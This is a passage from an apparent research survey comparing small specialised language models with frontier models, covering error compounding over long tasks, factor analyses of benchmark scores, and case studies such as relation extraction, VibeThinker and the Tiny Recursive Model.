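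Other effects make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the two smallest models, with 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Seeing their own earlier mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones, though versions trained to reason before answering avoided this. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns even when they were almost equally accurate on the first turn, so a single-step test would have missed a real difference in depth.

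The risk of failure at a given step can also depend on how long the whole task is. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on chains of simple arithmetic, with 800 runs at each length. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 runs of the short version but only 573 runs of the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

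Researchers haven't settled how an agent's risk of failing changes during realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fit METR's results reasonably well. In that model, a task that an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as one it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports an actual figure of a quarter to a sixth.

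Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao then showed that success curves can't establish a falling failure rate either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Two formulas that fit METR's data about equally well give maximum task lengths that differ by a factor of 20 when the agent must succeed 99% of the time.

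Someone choosing a small model for a long task should therefore test it on whole tasks of realistic length, because an estimate based on its single-step error rate could be too high or too low. Any of these causes may explain why small models fail on long command-line tasks.

### Narrow tasks with and without a ceiling

Suppose an insurer sorts 10,000 claims a month, and correcting a misfiled claim costs $5. Corrections cost $500 a month with a small model that has a 1% error rate, and $50 with a frontier model that has a 0.1% error rate. The small model already provides close to the most value possible on this task, because even a perfect model would save only another $500 a month. If the frontier model costs $500 a month more to run, the small model is the better choice.

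The insurer might instead want a model to handle whole claims by itself, including letters, phone calls, medical reports and payments. If a model that can manage longer and more complicated cases is always worth more, the small model does not catch up.

Competition can also remove the ceiling from a narrow task. People who submit false claims may use frontier models to write them, so a fraud detector that was good enough last year might not be this year. Fogelson and colleagues leave pure contests out of their framework because the result also depends on rivals' performance. In a winner-take-all contest, the frontier developer can win every time, however small its lead.

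Dangerous abilities can have a ceiling as well. If a criminal needs only a fixed level of skill to automate a phishing campaign, models built on small budgets will eventually reach it. A regulator therefore can't assume that today's harmless small models will stay harmless as developers release new versions.

These results all describe the limit and give no dates. Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time and that the gap can widen first. The date of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts the peak after about nine years, instead of 3.3, with an older estimate of α, 0.057.

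At Fogelson and colleagues' growth rates, the meek developer follows the same path as the frontier at 55% of the speed, so its delay in years keeps growing. It takes 10 years to reach what the frontier reached in 5.5, and 20 years to reach what the frontier reached in 11. Their scores on a bounded measure converge only because the frontier's later progress adds so little to its score.

The calculations also assume that better algorithms reach everyone at once. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If OpenAI achieved this with secret methods, developers on small budgets could fall further behind for years. The limit would still hold as long as some progress continued to reach them.

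## What benchmark scores across many models show

Small and frontier models may eventually converge on some measures, but they are still far apart on many benchmarks. Researchers have looked for patterns in these gaps using tables of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If one underlying ability explains nearly all the differences between models, a weak model is worse at everything and lacks depth. If many separate abilities are needed to explain them, a model could be strong in some and lack others, which would make it less broad.

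Most of these tables point to one ability, the general factor. Its cause is much less clear, as is whether we can learn anything from it about small models trained for a single task.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) usually starts by rescaling the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second captures the most remaining variation while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

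If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, which is at least zero, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) ÷ *K*

If every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 82% of the variance. With no correlation it explains 10%, which is the minimum because the shares of the ten components add up to 100%. With four benchmarks the minimum is 25%, so a given share is less impressive when there are fewer benchmarks.

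Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on science questions also tended to do well on programming, mathematics and games. The analysis filled in missing scores with those of the most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

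The second component was barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights to visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on.

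Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities and each takes separate work, but the scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

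The difference matters a great deal for narrow models. In a contingent world, a developer could train a small model in one ability without the rest, and it might match a frontier model in its own domain. In a deep world, the small model would probably fail on the hard cases of its task, because they would need the same general ability as other tasks.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be better evidence, but training on that data could also improve other abilities. One proposed test is to check whether an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for correlates with the first component.

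Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The combined score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as the deep view would predict. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, and the puzzles may have measured how well the models read images more than how well they reason.

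### How a uniform gap can look like missing breadth

Item-response models come from educational testing. They treat each language model as a student and each question or task as an exam item. In the simplest version, which *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies to planning problems, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

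*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. Suppose a frontier model has ability 2, a small model has ability 0, and ten tasks have difficulties from −4 to 5.

| Difficulty | Frontier model | Small model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| −3 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4.1 |
| −2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 |
| −1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22.2 |
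| 0 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 38.1 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22.2 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 10.1 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4.1 |

The small model's ability is 2 units lower than the frontier model's on every task, which divides its odds of success by e², or about 7.4. At a threshold of 50%, the frontier model passes seven tasks and the small model passes five, so the threshold makes this uniform gap look like two missing abilities. On the easiest task, the two models' scores are nearly equal, but the small model makes about seven times as many errors.

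The models also differ by two tasks at other thresholds: four versus two at 95%, and two versus none at 99%. We therefore can't tell from the number of tasks passed whether a small model lacks breadth or is uniformly weaker.

The order in which models fail is more informative. Under this formula, the small model can't beat the frontier model on any task, and the tasks it passes are always the easiest ones. A narrow model would pass hard tasks in its own domain and fail easier ones in other domains.

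VibeThinker-3B looks like this kind of model. Its GPQA-Diamond score puts it about 1.6 units of ability behind Gemini 3 Pro. If AIME scores respond to ability in the same way, a model that far behind should get about 70 on AIME, but VibeThinker-3B got 94.3. The difference is far more than one changed answer could explain, so a single ability score describes this model poorly.

More elaborate item-response models can represent such cases. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes one that gives each language model several abilities and each question a weight for each ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) keeps one overall score per language model but also places models and questions on a two-dimensional map, where a model is more likely to answer nearby questions correctly.

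### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind fitted

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the full table. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

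One number per model predicted the scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software-repair benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and several of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

Small differences in *C* can correspond to very large differences in the length of tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI found that each additional unit of *C* was associated with a time horizon about 40 times as long. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which implies that GPT-5 can complete tasks about 48 times as long.

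The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of this scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its domain. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is unsuitable for a narrow job or that it is harmless.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The difference between the two indices is a simple measure of specialization. Calculating it for a small model requires scores on at least two benchmarks in the domain and at least four overall.

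*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four and adds human test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score can't account for both patterns. The four-ability version also predicted left-out scores better than the one-ability version. But only 6% of the entries in its score table were filled, and repeated runs produced different sets of four abilities until the developers added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family tend to improve. The data therefore don't establish what the separate abilities are.

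### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked how the general factor has changed over time. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five core benchmarks:

- MMLU, exam questions in many subjects
- GSM8K, grade-school word problems
- MATH, competition problems
- HumanEval, short programming exercises
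- GPQA-Diamond

The first component held 90% of the variance.

Krakauer then left out GPQA-Diamond and analyzed each period separately:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

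The drop to 64% came with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second component rose to about 35%. Krakauer suggests that it separates "depth of search", on which reasoning models do well, from "breadth of recall", which depends on knowledge from training. That would fit the evidence that models of a fixed size have become more skilled but no better at recalling obscure facts. If so, a small reasoning model could be strong in search but weak in recall.

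The last period contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical test, so he treats the split as descriptive. Krakauer also shuffled the scores within each benchmark to see how large a first component chance could produce. With seven models, the first component explained at least 64% of the variance in 5% of the shuffled tables. Chance would produce a component that large more often with four models, so the last row can't establish a general factor in that period, let alone two.

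The labels are also uncertain. Krakauer puts GSM8K and HumanEval under recall in this analysis and under "execution" in another, and neither test depends much on obscure facts. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by late 2024. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities haven't diverged.

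Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark table. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another, but most of it follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so each model's leftover scores must nearly cancel out. If the leftover scores vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, with or without trade-offs. The positive correlations that remain, between MATH and GPQA-Diamond and between GSM8K and HumanEval, are more interesting.

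### One factor or eight

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) has a newer and larger table, with scores from July 2026 for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. (This is not the Zhu who studied looped networks.) A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and three standard rules for choosing the number of factors all gave one factor.

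Zhu then predicted each of four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. Predictions based on three factors were better than those based on one, reducing the squared error by about 4% of a benchmark's variance. The other eight benchmarks showed the same advantage. The advantage held for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Further abilities do seem to exist beneath the general one, but they improve the predictions only a little.

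Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reached a very different result. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight skills, including reading long documents, answering specialist questions and graduate-level reasoning. The number of parameters mattered for only one skill, following instructions truthfully, with a correlation of 0.72. On the other seven, they report that the best models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and training that closely matched the skill. If so, a small model with the right training could match much larger ones on most of these skills.

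Removing 30% of the models or any one task made little difference to the eight skills. However, human preferences in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers, correlated more strongly with a plain average of the task scores (0.86) than with an average of the eight skills (0.73).

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 |
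| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |

The studies disagree partly because they used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. The first three used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor with more variance than a single benchmark, along with a target of 85% of the total variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient with wide tables. It would keep more than a dozen factors in a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns. But it also kept only one factor in Zhu's table, so the choice of rule can't explain all of the disagreement.

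Another difference is that Maimon and colleagues required the eight skills to be uncorrelated, which splits any general ability among them and limits how strongly model size can correlate with all of them at once. The squares of the eight correlations with size can add up to at most 1. A correlation of 0.72 with one skill accounts for 0.52 of that total, and if the other seven shared the rest equally, each would have a correlation of only 0.26. The limit is approximate here because estimated skill scores aren't perfectly uncorrelated, but the method could hardly have found that size correlates strongly with every skill.

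The correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill at that benchmark, and that general ability has twice the standard deviation of each skill. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.8, and the first component of a four-benchmark table accounts for 85% of the variance. If we keep only models from a band of general ability half as wide, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the share to 62.5%. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' table had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, a narrow range compared with the gap between small and frontier models. Krakauer's separate periods may have the same problem, since models released within a few months of each other tend to be more alike.

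Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found almost the opposite about size. The dominant factor in scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard was largely a proxy for parameter count. According to Zhu, adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. This supports the view that small models are weaker across tasks, though size clearly doesn't explain all of the correlation.

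### What the tables leave out

Combining models from different years inflates the general factor. Among children aged 6 to 16, spelling and sprinting scores correlate because both improve with age, even if good spellers are no faster than their classmates. Language models similarly improve at everything with each generation. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each of the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's table, release date explained half the variance in the leading factor. Removing the trend also removes real progress, so the adjusted figure may understate what models have in common.

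Shared training data could also produce a general factor. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, which may give their models similar strengths. Developers also know which benchmarks customers look at and train for them. A developer that prepares separately for ten popular tests will raise all ten scores, just as improving a single underlying ability would. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models train for benchmarks more aggressively. Since many small models are open, their published scores may understate how far they trail the frontier on unfamiliar tasks.

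Very few narrow models appear in the tables, which is the most serious limit on using these scores to judge them. Krakauer's models are major releases from large developers, and Zhu restricts the conclusions to frontier configurations that have scores on the work-related benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues included many small models, but kept only those that gave valid answers to at least half of the test examples. A half-billion-parameter model that only labels relations between names would fail that check and have too few scores for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The general factor describes models built for general use, so we can't use it to predict how well a model built for one task will do that task.

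## Small specialised models against frontier models on single tasks

Direct comparisons on single tasks are more informative about narrow models than tables of general benchmark scores. Researchers have compared small and frontier models at labeling relations between names, at competition mathematics and programming, and at grid puzzles. In each case a small model beat some far larger ones, but it had been specially trained for the task and its rivals often had not, so it is hard to say how much we can learn about size from these results.

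### Labeling relations in text

Christou and Tsoumakas tested relation extraction, in which a model receives a sentence with two names marked and picks the relation between them from a fixed list. If a sentence says that Headley graduated from Northrop High School, for example, the correct label is "educatedAt". Seven of the test sets use general text, such as news and Wikipedia, and two use biographies and fiction.

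Many pairs of names have no relation on the list. In one of the general sets, TACRED, that is true of 78.6% of pairs, so a model that always answered "no relation" would be right most of the time without finding anything. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore used a version of the F1 score that gives no credit for these answers:

F1 = 2 × (relations labeled correctly) ÷ (relations the model named + relations actually present)

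Suppose a test contains 100 relations, and a model names 90, of which 76 are correct. Its F1 is (2 × 76) ÷ (90 + 100), or 0.80. Naming incorrect relations and missing correct ones both lower the score.

Five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters were fine-tuned on up to 200,000 labeled examples each. Training a model of half a billion parameters or less took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card. The best of these, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged 0.828 on general text, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It beat both on all seven datasets, but one of them, CoNLL04, barely tests reading because the prompt gives the type of each name and each ordered pair of types goes with exactly one relation. A lookup table from type pairs to relations therefore scores 1.000.

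### Training only one side

The small models had seen thousands of examples of how each dataset uses its labels. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only an instruction and the list of allowed labels, and GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, which uses no extended reasoning. The best small model also had two solved examples in each prompt. The size of its lead depends a good deal on those examples:

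| Fine-tuned model | Parameters | Solved examples in prompt | F1 on general text | Lead over GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 0 | 0.527 | −0.166 |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 2 | 0.735 | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0 | 0.714 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 2 | 0.828 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0 | 0.821 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 2 | 0.844 | 0.151 |

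When neither side gets examples, the half-billion-parameter model's lead shrinks to 2 points. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version only once and advise treating differences under 3 points as suggestive. The 3-billion-parameter model keeps nearly all of its lead, so fine-tuning can produce a large advantage without any examples in the prompt. The list of allowed labels also seems to have held the small models back, since removing it raised the two smallest models' scores by 4.7 points on average.

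RoBERTa-base, an older 125-million-parameter model that cannot write text, did just as well. Fine-tuned separately on each dataset, it averaged 0.826 on general text and beat both frontier models on all nine datasets. Models of very different designs reached about the same score with the labeled data, which suggests that the data produced most of the lead over the frontier models. Size mattered little once a model had enough training and examples. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.824, no better than the half-billion-parameter version.

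The small models partly learned how a particular annotator labels text. Their largest lead was on passages from novels, where the best small model scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324. GPT-4o had labeled those passages, and it used 90 labels outside the 48 in the official scheme. When Christou and Tsoumakas counted only the official labels, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.440 and the small model's barely changed. On the biographies, which humans labeled, the lead was much smaller, 0.917 to 0.832. About 23% of the biography test examples also appeared in the training data, but removing them lowered both scores by similar amounts.

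The fairest test of ability would fine-tune the frontier model on the same examples, or at least give it a well-chosen selection of them. Christou and Tsoumakas did neither, but they cite earlier work in which retrieving suitable examples improved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at this task. Lu and colleagues found that larger models tend to gain more from examples. A frontier model with the same training would probably do at least as well as the small ones. It might not do much better, because the best small model's 0.71 on TACRED is close to the 0.71 to 0.73 of strong systems built for the task.

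The unequal comparison can still be useful to a company that has labeled data and wants to choose a model, because the company may be unable to fine-tune a frontier model or unwilling to pay for one. The result shows that a small model can do this job well, but not that it has more ability than a frontier model, which Christou and Tsoumakas don't claim.

They also never tested the specialists outside their own kind of text. They did train some models on both kinds, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained this way scored 0.827 on general text and 0.825 on literary text, compared with 0.844 and 0.828 for versions trained on each kind alone. Adding the second kind of text lowered scores only slightly. But every test used a dataset from the model's training, so we don't know how these models would handle an unfamiliar list of relations.

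Some results suggest that small specialised models would be fragile. After the two smallest models were trained with examples in the prompt, removing the examples cut their average score from 0.778 to 0.373. One 3-billion-parameter model scored only 0.277 because it used labels from the wrong dataset, and another scored zero because it wrote out its reasoning instead of a label. GPT-5.4, a frontier model, also made formatting errors, and only 87% of its answers on the literary sets were labels from the list.

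### VibeThinker on mathematics and code

Competition mathematics allows a more equal comparison, because frontier developers also train heavily for it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe VibeThinker-1.5B, the predecessor of VibeThinker-3B, in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained mostly on mathematics, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions. They saved many versions of the model during fine-tuning and, for each branch of mathematics, kept the one with the best pass@k, a measure that favors models that can find several different routes to a solution. They then averaged the weights of the chosen versions.

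Reinforcement learning then made the successful routes more likely. If the model solves a problem in every attempt or in none, there is little to learn from it, so training gives each problem a weight

*w* = exp(−λ*D*)

where *D* measures how far the success rate is from 50% and λ sets how strongly that matters. With λ = 1, a problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it solves seven times out of eight has a weight of 0.73.

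These two stages cost about $7,800 in computing, not counting the original training of Alibaba's model. They raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 4.3 to 74.4, compared with 70.0 for the first version of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, its score rose from 0 to 51.1. It reached only 46.7 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek R1 scored 71.5.

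VibeThinker-3B followed in June 2026. Xu and colleagues list its scores beside those of Gemini 3 Pro, and the last column below divides the small model's error rate by the larger model's:

| Benchmark | VibeThinker-3B | Gemini 3 Pro | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.7 | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.4 | 96.0 | 2.2 |
| BruMO 2025 (mathematics) | 93.8 | 98.3 | 3.6 |
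| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 97.5 | 4.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 76.4 | 83.1 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 87.4 | 1.6 |
| OJBench (programming) | 38.6 | 58.8 | 1.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 74.5 | 70.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.2 | 91.9 | 3.7 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the GPQA-Diamond gap to a shortage of stored knowledge, in line with their view that reasoning compresses better than facts do. One of their experiments supports this. They had the model attempt each problem 32 times and check five important claims from each attempt. They then chose the answer by a vote, weighting each attempt by the fifth power of the share of its claims that passed, so one failed claim cut an attempt's weight to about a third. This removed 57% of the errors on HMMT but only 9% on GPQA-Diamond. More attempts can fix a reasoning error,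 but they rarely help if the model doesn't know a necessary fact.

The table doesn't divide neatly into reasoning and knowledge, however. On OJBench, which tests difficult programming problems with computer-checkable answers, the gap is 20 points, almost as large as on GPQA-Diamond. VibeThinker-3B also makes about four times as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro on HMMT, although a few problems account for that difference. The model still seems to have a deficit in mathematics and programming, though a smaller one than in knowledge.

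The GPQA-Diamond score also isn't a pure measure of knowledge. Training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16.4 to 46.7 without adding parameters, probably in part by teaching it to reason through the questions and answer in the right form. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, does better on GPQA-Diamond, with 76.2, and scores 84.0 on AIME 2026. Some of VibeThinker-3B's weakness in science may therefore come from the focus of its training rather than its size.

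### Whether VibeThinker had seen the answers

A small model could score well on a public benchmark by memorizing it. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues removed any training example for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question. They also note that Alibaba released the underlying model in September 2024, before the 2025 competitions, so Alibaba could not have trained it on those questions. But Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model later, and at that stage only the filter guards against memorization. The filter would miss a question that someone had reworded or translated.

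VibeThinker-3B faced a better test on programming contests that the website LeetCode held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, a few weeks before the model's release. Each model wrote four independent solutions to each of 32 problems, and a solution counted only if it passed every hidden test on its first submission:

| Model | Solutions accepted out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 128 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 127 |
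| Gemini 3 Flash | 124 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 123 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 |

Memorized answers do not easily explain this result. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in a single contest, where several other models also failed exactly four times, so one hard problem may account for most of them. However, the contests were too easy to separate the best models, and their problems resemble the thousands of earlier programming problems available for training. The results show that VibeThinker-3B can solve new problems of a familiar kind. OJBench is more informative about the hardest problems.

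### A puzzle solver with 7 million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model is far smaller and isn't a language model. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained it to turn one grid of symbols into another, with a separate version for each type of puzzle. It has only two layers but uses them many times. The network keeps the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, which are numbers with no direct meaning as an answer. It then repeats these steps:

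1. Update the notes six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous notes.
2. Update the answer once, using the notes.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 three times in all, which completes one round.
4. Start another round from the new answer and notes, for up to 16 rounds.

The network runs 336 times over sixteen rounds, which is equivalent to passing the puzzle through 672 layers. It is trained to give the correct answer at the end of every round, so it learns to improve a partly wrong answer. A language model that writes its answer one token at a time can't change an earlier token.

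Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the two-layer Sudoku version on 1,000 very hard puzzles, each with 1,000 reshuffled copies that still obey the rules. It solved 87.4% of 423,000 new puzzles. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini solved none. A four-layer version solved only 79.5%, probably because a larger network memorizes a small training set more easily.

The design that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes, even though both are grid puzzles. Another design solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus.

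The Tiny Recursive Model attracted the most attention for its results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of colored grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. With two tries at each puzzle, the model scored 44.6% on the first version of the benchmark and 7.8% on the harder second version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%. The best general model in the comparison, xAI's Grok 4, scored 66.7% and 16.0%.

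### Where the ARC score comes from

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) analysed a released copy of the model that scored 40% with one try. They found that the score depended on a label identifying each puzzle. The network receives a set of learned numbers for that label along with the grid. When the researchers replaced the label with a blank one or with another puzzle's, accuracy fell to zero, although the grid was unchanged.

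The label matters so much because of how the Tiny Recursive Model is trained. It trains on the worked examples of the test puzzles, though not on their final answers, and seems to store each puzzle's rule under its label. It would need more training before it could attempt a newly invented puzzle, whereas a language model has to work out the rule from the examples in its prompt.

The model also produces 1,000 recolored, rotated, flipped or shifted versions of each puzzle, solves them all and takes a vote. Without the vote, accuracy fell from 40% to 29.25%. Repeated passes through the network mattered much less. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first of the four recursion steps, and running two more steps than the model had trained with did not improve it.

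Recursion helps more on Sudoku. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) retrained the Tiny Recursive Model three times and got an average of 83.6% with 16 rounds, which rose to 92.1% with 320 rounds. Sudoku requires a long chain of deductions, each dependent on earlier ones, so extra passes can carry the chain further.

### Successors and general models

Baek and colleagues also built a successor that adds a little learned randomness at each step, so repeated runs can explore different solutions. It solved 96.1% of the hard Sudokus by voting over 20 runs, and scored 50.3% and 9.5% on the two versions of ARC-AGI.

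Their other tests revealed a weakness in the original Tiny Recursive Model, which always gives the same answer to the same puzzle. If its training data contain several correct answers to a puzzle, it tends to blend them into one that breaks the rules. They tested both models on placing the remaining queens on a board so that no two attack each other, a puzzle that often has several solutions. The original model solved 66.8% of 8 × 8 boards and 17.5% of 10 × 10 boards, while the new model solved 99.5% and 89.7% with a single run.

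*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) describes a model with 13.6 million parameters that scored 98.4% on Sudoku, 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper also tests how well recursive models handle cases just outside their training. In one task, the model fills in the missing operators in an arithmetic expression so that it equals a target number. On targets from 0 to 101, the range used in training, the older Tiny Recursive Model scored 98.8% and the new model 96.3%. On targets from 102 to 201, the older model fell to 36.2% and the new one to 71.2%, so testing only on the training range would have made the older model look slightly better.

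Even these successors score well below general models on ARC-AGI. In 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau listed a system built around Grok 4 that scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The best small recursive network above, from a year later, scored 59.5% and 11.7%.

Small specialised models have kept their lead on Sudoku for longer, but the evidence for it is thin. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that two general Qwen models of 27 and 30 billion parameters solved none of the hard Sudokus, but neither is a frontier model or was trained on the puzzles. A general model that can run code could write a short program to solve them, so being better at solving them without code may have little practical value.

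### Tasks on which small models win

The tasks in these comparisons require an answer in a fixed form, such as a label from a list, a number, a program or a filled grid. A small network therefore doesn't have to use any of its limited capacity for inferring what kind of response someone wants. Results on the queens puzzle suggest that having only one correct answer also helps, at least for a network that can't give more than one.

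Most of the tasks also come with plenty of labeled examples, or an easy way to make them. Christou and Tsoumakas had up to 200,000 examples for each model. Jolicoeur-Martineau had only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, but used the rules of the game to turn them into a million. A company that wants to classify its own contracts may have a few hundred examples and no rule for producing more, so its small model could do much worse than these results suggest.

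Automatically checkable answers matter most for VibeThinker. If a computer can tell whether an answer is right, the model can practise on a very large number of problems without a person grading each attempt. The check can also help after training, because the user can reject a wrong program and ask for another. Relation labels can't be checked automatically, but small models still did well on them, so labels from people can replace the automatic check.

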